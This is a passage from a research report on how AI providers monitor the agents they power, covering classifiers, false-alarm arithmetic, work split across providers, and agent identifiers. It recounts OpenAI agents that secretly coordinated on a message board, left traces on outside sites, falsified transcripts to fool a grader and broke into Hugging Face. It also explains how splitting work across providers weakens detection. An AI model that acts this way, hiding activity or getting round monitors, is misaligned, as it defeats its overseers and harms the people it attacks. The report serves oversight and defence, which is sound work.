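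Her main evidence was that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had found a way to communicate, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack. She expected agents' abilities to keep improving quickly and feared that later agents would be better at hiding from people. She thought a hidden deployment could then bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually lead to an AI takeover.

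Readers raised several objections. One listed possible routes to a takeover, such as a biological weapon or a sudden coup by robots, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. That objection partly misses the forecast, because Cotra put a date only on the first step. Another reader questioned the word "rogue", since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task and found that hiding information helped. That could well be true, but the agents would still be hidden from their developer, even if they were only after a better test score.

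A third criticism was that OpenAI should have run the tests on machines with no internet connection. If that is right, the incident is partly evidence of weak containment, and better isolation could delay the outcome Cotra fears even if models keep improving.

It also provides little evidence about whether an abandoned OpenClaw agent could keep running on the open internet. Agents hidden inside an AI company would already have a powerful model and plenty of hardware, and the company would pay for both. An agent outside would have to find a model, hardware and money itself.

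## What can a model provider see of the agents it powers?

A model provider receives a copy of nearly everything that the agents it powers read and write, but it sees far less of how their actions affect other people.

### What reaches the provider

Each request usually includes the agent's persona file, its notes and the conversation so far, so the last request in a run often contains a record of most of the run.

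| What the provider receives | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Instructions, notes, web pages the agent has read | The operator can invent an innocent purpose |
| Outputs | Drafts, code, plans | The operator may never use them |
| Requested tool actions | The command or email the model wants | The framework may not carry them out |
| Account | Sign-up details and history | The user may have stolen it, or may be a relay's customer |
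| Payment | A cardholder or company | The card may belong to somebody else |
| Network address | The machine that sent the request | It may be a rented server or a service that hides locations |
| Timing | Regular or round-the-clock activity | Harmless agents keep the same hours |

The framework carries out the model's requests on the operator's machine, where the provider can't see. In the earlier example of an agent looking for a flat, the provider would see the model's request to email a landlord and, in the next call, the framework's report that the email had gone out. It can't check that report, and it won't learn how the landlord reacted unless the agent later reads a reply. It also can't see other programs on the machine, or the operator's accounts with GitHub, a bank or another provider.

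The model's own account of events is unreliable too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers using it, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords and keys that did not work. A provider that believed every such claim would count break-ins that never happened.

Some harmful activity uses the model only once. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. A program like that can run for months without contacting the model, so the provider may see the request for the code but never its use.

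### Contracts that narrow the view

Some business customers, such as hospitals and banks, don't want a provider to keep their data. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs after answering. It can still run an automatic check as each request arrives, and it still has the account and billing records. But if a victim complains two weeks later, the provider has no conversation to review. It also can't easily compare this week's requests with last week's, which is often how providers spot a pattern.

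Providers generally offer these contracts to organisations, so an opportunistic operator with a personal account is unlikely to have one. But someone who steals a key from an organisation with such a contract would get the same privacy.

Many companies buy models through a cloud company instead of directly from the developer. The cloud company then has the customer's name and payment details, and often runs the model on its own machines. Depending on the contract, the developer may see only part of the traffic or none of it. The cloud company may be able to see more than the developer would in a direct sale, particularly if it also rents the operator the machine the agent runs on. But it may have promised its customers not to read their prompts, and its staff may know less than the developer's about how people misuse the model.

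### From a single request to a ban

Monitoring usually begins with a classifier, a program that scores each request or answer for signs of misuse. OpenAI uses classifiers to stop some dangerous hacking requests from reaching its models. Classifiers are fast enough to check every request, but they can miss an attack that an operator has split into small pieces. In the espionage campaign, the attackers' framework gave Claude tasks such as scanning a network or testing a password, and each looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms doing defensive testing.

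A provider can then look at a whole account's activity over time. A single network scan is ordinary work for a security tester, but scans of thirty unrelated organisations in a few days are harder to explain. Anthropic wrote that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the attack involved several requests a second, far more than a person could type.

A provider can then look for related accounts. They might share a payment card, a network address or an unusual phrase in their instructions, or they might regularly start work at the same minute. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that were promoting a self-described "expert community" in Israel, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The accounts originated in Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer direct access, so the regional block had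 not kept their users out.

People investigate the most serious cases. Anthropic spent ten days establishing the extent of the espionage campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It notified victims and worked with the authorities. Its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyze the data. Banning accounts one at a time limits the damage early, but it can also warn the operators that they have been detected.

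A ban stops the account, not the agent, which the operator can connect to another model.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. It has a test that catches 80% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent ones. The results would be:

> true alarms = 100 × 80% = 80
>
> false alarms = 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

Only about one flagged account in 126 is malicious, even though the test sounds accurate. Banning every flagged account would cut off nearly 10,000 innocent customers to stop 80 malicious ones. Investigating each account for half an hour would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of work for one person.

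Most of the alarms are false because malicious accounts are rare. If 10,000 of the million accounts were malicious, the same test would produce 8,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half of the flagged accounts would deserve a ban. A provider can get a similar improvement by testing only a riskier group, such as accounts that run a known attack framework, but it will miss malicious accounts outside that group.

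A second test that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes would leave 64 malicious accounts and about 100 innocent ones flagged, few enough for people to investigate. But the two tests together would miss 36 of the 100 malicious accounts.

Agents make so many requests that a provider can use evidence that is weak for any single request. The example agent in the cost estimates makes 1,440 calls a month. If a classifier flags 1% of innocent requests and 5% of malicious ones, an innocent agent will collect about 14 flags a month and a malicious one about 72. An innocent agent would almost never collect 72 by chance.

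That calculation assumes that an innocent customer's false alarms occur at random. Often they don't, because some people's legitimate work consistently looks like an attack. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the intruders' commands with commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. A second test of the same malicious commands would probably have made the same mistake.

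### What providers have caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic has not published when the campaign began, so the case is poor evidence of how quickly a provider notices an attack.

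A later collection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. One group, probably based in Changsha, China, targeted roughly fifty organisations. It also had 13 agents that collected material from websites on a schedule, and some of its systems kept working while their owners were away. These agents and systems are among the closest examples in the providers' reports to the unsupervised agents described earlier.

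Anthropic identified two of this group's operators as undergraduates and knew that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. People who use an assistant for everything tend to reveal this sort of detail. An agent may reveal even more, because the framework sends its notes to the provider even if the operator has forgotten what is in them.

Account details are much less useful when an attacker uses a stolen key. Associates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners'. A provider that checked only names and payments would have seen paying customers in good standing. It would have had a better chance of noticing the misuse if it compared each customer's requests with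 their usual work. For example, a shop's customer service bot would not normally scan political parties' websites.

OpenAI's best-known recent cases involve propaganda. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the organisation's published material was these employees' own research. Software that looks for machine-written text would therefore have missed much of the operation.

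*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators revealed their activity by using ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. The updates provided information about campaigns that had not previously been linked to Russia. The people behind the accounts in OpenAI's June report made a similar mistake when they asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed how they avoided detection.

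The Iranian campaign used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Both campaigns depended heavily on people, so they are only indirect evidence of how well OpenAI can spot an agent working alone. OpenAI may also not have seen all of either operation. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one company's model.

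### Why nobody knows the catch rate

These reports show that providers catch some serious misuse, but not what share of it they catch. That share would be:

> catch rate = cases caught ÷ (cases caught + cases missed)

A provider can measure the first number but, almost by definition, not the second. The published cases are only part of the first number, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones, which it warns aren't typical. If it publishes twice as many next year, that could mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to include more cases.

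A finding of no misuse is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable and Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Fable and Mythos have extra safeguards against hacking, which may well have deterred attackers, but Anthropic would have reported the same finding if it had failed to detect other misuse.

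A provider could roughly estimate what share of malicious operators it catches. It could hire testers to behave like malicious operators and count how many it flags, though the result would depend on how realistic the testers were. It could also compare the cases it flagged with those that others found. If, hypothetically, security companies discovered 50 attacks that used its model and the provider had already flagged 20 of them, its catch rate would be 40% for attacks conspicuous enough for outsiders to notice. This comparison is difficult because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

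### OpenAI's own agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could see much more of what its own agents were doing than any provider can see of a customer's. It owned the models and the machines they were supposed to stay on, it could read the models' raw reasoning, and nobody was using a false name or a stolen card. Yet OpenAI did not find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

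There had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI's technical report gives a fuller timeline:

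| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first note asking other agents for help | Nobody is known to have noticed |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of the activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Caused an outage in an internal service they had taken over | OpenAI investigated, rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
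| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack itself |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised another alert |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

The agents had therefore been leaving one another messages for about ten weeks when OpenAI made the connection. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

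OpenAI's staff investigated the alert on 27 June, traced it to the right test and found the message board, but decided that they didn't need to stop the run. They had the information but misjudged how much it mattered, so better visibility would not have fixed the problem.

### What the logs contained

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the week of 7 to 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Their work doesn't cover how OpenAI responded, so the evidence on who noticed comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

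The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of the agents using it were taking part in the attack. The attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR could not explain why so many runs ended at once. OpenAI only began responding a week later, so it does not seem to have stopped the attack deliberately.

These records were unusually good. METR estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' virtual computers had been resetting. They also had no timestamps for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct when each one happened.

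Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained false records, in which an agent had successfully disguised at least one command as a different one. The agents did this to hide how they had got their answers, because they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting its records afterwards, but could not rule this out.

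OpenAI gave a more reassuring account in its technical report, writing that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may be compatible if those logs are separate from the transcripts that METR read. A provider whose model powers a customer's agent usually has no such second record, only the conversation sent by the framework, which the customer controls.

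The records were also hard to read because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. A provider could hardly spend this much on every suspicious customer, so it has to use much less evidence to decide which accounts to examine.

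### How far the case applies to customers

OpenAI argues that it watches its customers more closely than it watched these tests. For the tests, it had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says in its technical report that the classifiers would have flagged the dangerous activity, and METR thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI also ran some of the agents' transcripts through another check used in its products, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. That check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

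The incident is therefore a good test of whether having the data is enough, but a poor test of the filters on public products, which would also face different opponents. OpenAI's agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and nobody had given them a cover story, whereas the attackers in the espionage campaign had prepared one.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident. An alert also only helps if somebody acts on it, so it may matter more that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Pausing an internal test delays some research, but applying the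 same rule to customers would interrupt many innocent businesses, for the reasons in the base-rate example.

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions on its systems but could not tell which model was behind them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Once the two companies shared their findings, they linked the attack to OpenAI's agents in less than a day.

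That clue would probably be missing if the agent belonged to a customer. The victim would see the address of the customer's server or of a machine the agent had hijacked. Neither would identify the model provider, so the victim would not know whom to contact.

Outsiders also discovered much of what OpenAI's agents did elsewhere. In September 2026, independent researchers reported that agents apparently built by OpenAI had left messages on a German wiki. The researchers then found at least 12 more sites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) cites six sets of investigators for a similar count, and the two lists probably overlap. The researchers think these agents had permission to use the web and were different from the ones that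 attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI may have known about some of this activity without publishing it. It had already acknowledged that its agents had targeted other sites. But many of the traces were small. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, the agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. In a provider's records, each edit would look much like any other visit to a website. The teacher could more easily recognise the edits as unwanted, but would have had no easy way to find out whose agents had made them.

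## What goes unseen when an agent uses several providers?

Each provider sees only the requests sent to it, so when an agent divides its work among several companies' models, often only the operator has the full record. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun claimed to have run it this way. Many people use several providers for legitimate reasons, so the practice is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

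### Why ordinary agents use several models

Price is the most obvious reason for an agent to use several providers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. An agent can use a cheap model to check whether anything has happened and an expensive one to respond. Software can make this choice automatically. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that one such system, RouteLLM, cut costs by 85% on one set of test questions and 45% on another.

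Reliability matters too, because an agent that runs overnight needs a fallback if its usual provider is down. Speed may matter more than price to many customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that 77.1% of default routing settings in its sample favoured performance.

Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every kind of work. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones.

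The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, though some of those firms may have bought both models from the same company. Using several models is probably more common among people who run agents. Coding agents and general-purpose agents dominate the largest applications on the router OpenRouter, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), and its customers chose it partly because they wanted to be able to switch. An alert for every customer who uses a second provider would therefore be almost useless.

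Most of the firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their work to one of them, so in ordinary use one provider usually has most of the record. Even the best-placed provider sees least when an operator divides the work evenly, whatever the reason.

### Who sees what

| Arrangement | What each provider sees | What an intermediary sees | Who could assemble the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
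| Separate accounts | Its own share of the requests, with the operator's account and payment details | There is no intermediary | Only the operator |
| Router | Its own share, often with a code in place of the customer's name | All requests sent through it, with the customer's account and payment details | The operator, and the router if it keeps the content |
| Relay | Its own share, under an account that the operator does not hold | All requests sent through it, and whatever the operator gave to sign up and pay | The operator, and the relay if it keeps the content |
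| Mix that includes a locally run model | Only the requests sent to it | Only the requests sent through it | Only the operator |

These shares can overlap. If an agent changes models halfway through a task, the framework normally sends the second provider the whole conversation, including the first model's work, even if that model ran locally. Much more goes unseen when the operator gives whole tasks to different models, because each task can start with a new conversation.

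Apart from the agent's operator, a router is the only party that does business openly and can see activity across providers. In *The 2025 State of AI Report*, OpenRouter analysed metadata from more than 100 trillion tokens and claimed a "bird's-eye view" of the world's model traffic. Metadata can show which model a customer used and when, but not what the customer asked for. OpenRouter keeps prompts only if a customer opts in, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a third-party record of changes to companies' terms. A router could check each request as it passed, but it might have no record of the content to review later.

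Relays can see just as much. Wu and colleagues explain that a relay decrypts each request before forwarding it, even though the connections on either side are encrypted. A request may also pass through several relays in turn. The provider at the end of the chain would need every relay's cooperation to reach the operator, and an unofficial reseller has little reason to help.

### How much evidence is lost

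Suppose a provider gives every action a suspicion score. Innocent agents' scores average 0 and a malicious agent's average 0.3, and in both cases the scores have a variance of 1. A single score is then nearly worthless, because chance moves it up or down by much more than 0.3. Over many actions, however, the chance variations partly cancel out:

> signal strength = average shift × √(number of actions)
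>
> one provider, 100 actions: 0.3 × √100 = 3.0 standard deviations
>
> one of four providers, 25 actions: 0.3 × √25 = 1.5 standard deviations

If one provider sees all 100 actions and sets its threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, it will flag 1% of innocent agents and about 75% of malicious ones.

Now suppose the agent sends 25 actions to each of four providers. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%, each provider can flag only about 0.25% of innocent agents, which requires a threshold of 2.81. Each provider then has less than a 10% chance of catching the malicious agent, and the chance that at least one does is about 33%.

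The providers could catch more malicious agents if they accepted more false alarms. If each one flagged 1% of innocent agents, at least one would catch the malicious agent about 60% of the time, but together they would flag nearly 4% of innocent agents. A provider that caught the malicious agent would stop only a quarter of its work.

The table below shows how the result changes if some providers combine their evidence or the operator uses more providers. The combined false-alarm rate is 1% in every case.

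| Who sees the 100 actions | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| One provider sees all of them | 75% |
| Four providers, three of which combine their evidence | 58% |
| Four providers, two of which combine their evidence | 43% |
| Four providers, none of which combine their evidence | 33% |
| Ten providers, none of which combine their evidence | 15% |

The example assumes that the operator divides the work evenly, every action is equally suspicious, scores vary independently, and the agent stops after 100 actions. Real agents will break all of these assumptions to some degree.

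An uneven split makes the agent easier for the main provider to detect. A provider that saw 90 of the 100 actions would catch the agent about 70% of the time on its own, at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the agent kept going until each of the four providers had seen 100 actions, at least one would catch it about 97% of the time. Splitting the work may therefore only delay detection of an agent that runs for months, but the agent can do a lot of harm before it is caught.

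A single blatant request can make the split irrelevant, since whichever provider receives it may ban the account at once.

The most doubtful assumption is that the scores are independent, because an innocent customer's false alarms often aren't random. Even a correlation of 0.05 between any two scores would cut the single provider's detection rate from 75% to about 14%. Four separate providers would have a detection rate of about 11%, so combining their evidence would hardly help. Pooling removes random errors but not a mistake that every provider's classifier makes about the same customer.

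Splitting work across providers can also hide more than the example suggests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes research since 2024 that found people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own. Each piece of the work may not look suspicious enough to produce a score that could be added up, because the harm is visible only when the pieces are seen together. *Magnet* (2026) recommends tracking what a user has been able to produce over time, but a provider can't do that for work its customers send elsewhere.

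### What providers share

In the worked example, the providers could recover the lost evidence without exchanging any conversations. Each would add up its own 25 scores and share the subtotal. Together, the four subtotals equal the total a single provider would have had, which brings the detection rate back to 75%.

The harder problem is identifying which four accounts' activity to add together. Providers could compare details such as payment cards, phone numbers and network addresses. This would work well if an operator used the same card everywhere, but poorly if the operator used four stolen API keys. A wrong match would add one person's suspicious activity to someone else's total.

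No public arrangement appears to pool scores in this way. The best-established channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive to profile attackers and improve their monitoring, among other safety purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

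The agreement could cover some account indicators, because its examples of threats include "potential threat actors" and "cyber-threat indicators". But it defines threats as attempts to access models without authorisation or to manipulate them. An agent that harasses a stranger from an ordinary paid account does not obviously fit that definition, or either of the other two categories. The Forum made the scope narrow so that specialists would receive information they could act on.

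In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information on security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which had helped them improve their systems. The report gave no figures for accounts shared or banned, so it is impossible to tell how often a warning from one company has led another to an attacker. The Forum also planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of frontier models.

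In April, three members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet, planned to also use the channel to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Competitors can evidently cooperate against suspicious customers when their own products are at stake, but they have less commercial reason to do so when the victim is someone else, such as a volunteer programmer.

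Other schemes mostly concern software flaws and attacks rather than customers:

- In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential services would share information about vulnerabilities, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported.
- The same month, Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, made the case for an "AI threat fusion center".
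- In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as reported by Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.
- In September OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

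The last of these might eventually be the most useful here, because a body with rules for its members could require them to answer one another's questions about an account. For now, companies can contact each other directly, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after the July break-in, but only if they know whom to ask.

### What routers could do

A router already has a record of which requests came from the same customer, so it doesn't have to match accounts across companies. It could run one classifier over all those requests and close a single account, instead of waiting for four providers to each close their own.

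OpenRouter already has some of the necessary powers. According to ConductAtlas, it can suspend or limit a customer's keys when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect the service or its users. It also scans uploaded files for malware and child sexual abuse material, and is legally required to report the latter, according to the same source. A router can therefore have duties separate from those of the companies whose models it sells. But scanning files for known illegal material is much easier than judging whether a month of an agent's activity is harmful.

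OpenRouter may soon be able to learn more about its customers. Stripe, a payments company, agreed in August 2026 to buy the router, which connects customers to more than 400 models from over 80 providers. Constellation Research's *Stripe buys OpenRouter* quotes OpenRouter praising Stripe's skill at managing fraud and abuse. A payments company may recognise a card used for fraud elsewhere, which a model provider usually can't. The sale would also put records of payments and AI use under one owner, which some honest customers will dislike.

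A reasonable minimum for a router would be to know who its customers are, act on a provider's warning across all the models it sells, and keep metadata long enough to answer a complaint. This would mainly affect careless and opportunistic operators. A determined operator can open separate accounts or use a relay, so strict duties that apply only to routers could push the worst customers towards sellers that don't cooperate with anyone.

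### Passing an identifier upstream

Providers also let an application label each request with a code for the user who made it. If one user of a popular chat app asks for help with a weapon, the provider can block that user without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends but doesn't require this code, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. Anthropic has a similar optional field, which should not contain a name, email address or phone number, according to *Class*, its reference page for programmers.

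Developers often make the identifier by hashing an email address or account number, which scrambles it in a way that is hard to reverse but always gives the same result for the same input. Under its policy, OpenAI completely blocks an identifier after a high-confidence violation. The current grounds it mentions for restricting identifiers are suspicious biological and chemical activity, so this check may do little about harassment or fraud.

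Some intermediaries pass these codes along. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the company's router-like service forwards the same code to whichever provider handles the request, even if the first choice fails and another provider takes over. Two providers could therefore discover that they had served the same person, but only if they compared codes.

OpenRouter adds its customer's label to a hashed identity and never forwards the label itself, according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*. If the customer supplies no label, all of its requests reach the provider under one identity. Organisations can also register their users with OpenRouter and mark them as inactive, but this does not block the users' requests.

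The code is weak against rogue agents because the developer chooses it. That makes sense for a chat app, whose developer wants to keep the service running and can point out the one bad user. But someone who runs their own agents is both the developer and the user, and can leave the code out or make one up. The code would be useful against malicious operators only if the router issued it and tied it to a customer whose identity the router had checked. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* already advises developers to make their users log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

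Codes from different sources may not match either. If one router hashes an email address and another hashes an account number, the same operator will have two unrelated codes. Providers would have to agree on what to hash and how.

### Privacy, competition and the providers left out

If providers shared information, people would lose some of the privacy they gain by using several providers. FitzGerald counts that privacy as an advantage of agents like OpenClaw. Exchanging subtotals is much less intrusive than exchanging conversations, but a shared list of suspicious people is sensitive even if it contains nothing they wrote. Hashing the list protects those people less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them and look for matches.

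False alarms would also do more damage if providers automatically copied one another's bans. A wrongly banned customer can now go to another company, but under that system they could lose access to every leading model at once. A shared warning should therefore prompt a provider to examine an account, not to close it. Providers could limit the warnings to cases that a person has confirmed, let them expire and give customers a way to appeal. They would catch fewer malicious operators, but without these safeguards nobody could check the blacklist for mistakes.

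Competition law is a reasonable worry because the companies are rivals. Sharing customer information could reveal who buys what, and a joint refusal to serve someone could look like a boycott. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information antitrust and export-control law allows them to share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole also wanted clarity on when information given voluntarily to the government could become public.

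A 2015 US law that gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats was also close to expiring in November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). But the Forum has exchanged threat information for more than a year under rules that it says comply with antitrust law, so antitrust law is not a complete barrier. The safest approach is probably to share technical indicators without prices or sales figures, and to let each company decide independently how to respond.

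Small providers are harder to include in information sharing. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most of them serving open-weight models. Few are likely to have a team of investigators, and the Forum has only six members. If only large companies had to share information, operators could move to small ones. If every company had to meet the same standard, the cost could drive small companies out and leave the large ones with less competition. Checks by routers would partly solve this, because a check by OpenRouter would cover the requests it passes to dozens of small hosts. Small hosts could also receive confirmed warnings without running their own investigations teams.

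None of these measures reveals what an operator does with an open-weight model on their own machine, but they can still help when only part of the work happens there. Suppose the fourth provider in the worked example is a local model, so nobody monitors 25 of the 100 actions. The other three would catch the agent about 30% of the time separately and 61% if they combined their evidence. That assumes the local actions are no more suspicious than the rest, but a careful operator would probably run the most revealing ones locally. If an operator runs everything locally, the providers have no evidence to combine, and the only outsiders who can notice the agent are the people and services it deals with.

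## Can an agent be traced to a responsible person?

A website or victim can see an agent but not which model it runs on. When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post, Shambaugh could see its GitHub account but not which company's model had written the post, so he did not know which provider to complain to. An agent identifier would have given him somewhere to send the complaint. Because the agent's framework attaches the identifier, it would stay the same when the operator switched models. It could work even for an agent running an open-weight model on a home computer, where no provider monitors it.

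The technology for tracing an agent to a responsible person largely exists, but it works only if operators cooperate or services require its use. So far, an agent can prove that it belongs to a particular web address, but there is no general way to trace that address to a person.

### Where the idea came from

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases. A unique identifier could link an action to the agent, its user and the companies that developed and deployed it. An "agent card" could add information about the agent.

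*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. It compares this to aviation, where an ID identifies one Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about others. If one OpenClaw agent harasses somebody, the cause may be its persona file. A website should then block that agent and leave the others alone. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified where a system could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting real people. By that standard, the flat-hunting agent in the earlier example needs an ID to email landlords, but probably not to read listings.

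A later paper by Chan and others, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), explains why ordinary login credentials are not enough. Many apps use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another service without knowing the password. An OAuth token can't link an agent's activity at one service to its activity at another, or link a subagent to the agent that created it, so a thousand agents run by one operator could appear unrelated.

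South and colleagues (2025) added permissions in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Under their definition, outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the action. South and colleagues thought this could be much like letting a calendar app read one's appointments. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

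### How an identifier would work

For the flat-hunting agent, a complete scheme would have five steps:

1. An issuer, such as a bank, an identity company or a state registry, checks the operator's passport and records which identifier belongs to that person.
2. The framework creates a pair of linked keys and keeps the private one on the operator's machine. The issuer certifies the public one in a credential that lists the agent's permissions and an expiry date. The credential might let the agent email landlords for 30 days but not pay a deposit.
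3. The framework signs each request with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone who holds the private key can produce it.
4. The website checks the signature, the permissions, the expiry date and whether the issuer has revoked the identifier.
5. If the agent starts abusing landlords, the website reports it. The issuer revokes the identifier, which shuts the agent out of every site that checks, and contacts the operator. If a court orders it, the issuer names the operator.

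All of this depends on the passport check. If an issuer accepts any email address instead, the signatures will be valid but won't be traceable to a person. The issuer also has to recognise a person who comes back for a second identifier after losing the first. Otherwise, a malicious operator can replace a revoked identifier in a few minutes.

The credential gets more complicated when agents create other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent a subagent from receiving more permissions than the agent above it had. If several people share an agent, one may withdraw permission while the others still want to use it. VERA, a system in the survey, cancels that person's link but keeps the agent's access as long as another independent authorisation remains valid.

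Payment companies have gone further than most, because they need to know exactly what a customer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties the customer's signed permission to the contents of a particular transaction and returns a receipt, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). Other researchers have proposed additions to stop anyone from using the same permission twice.

### Signed web requests

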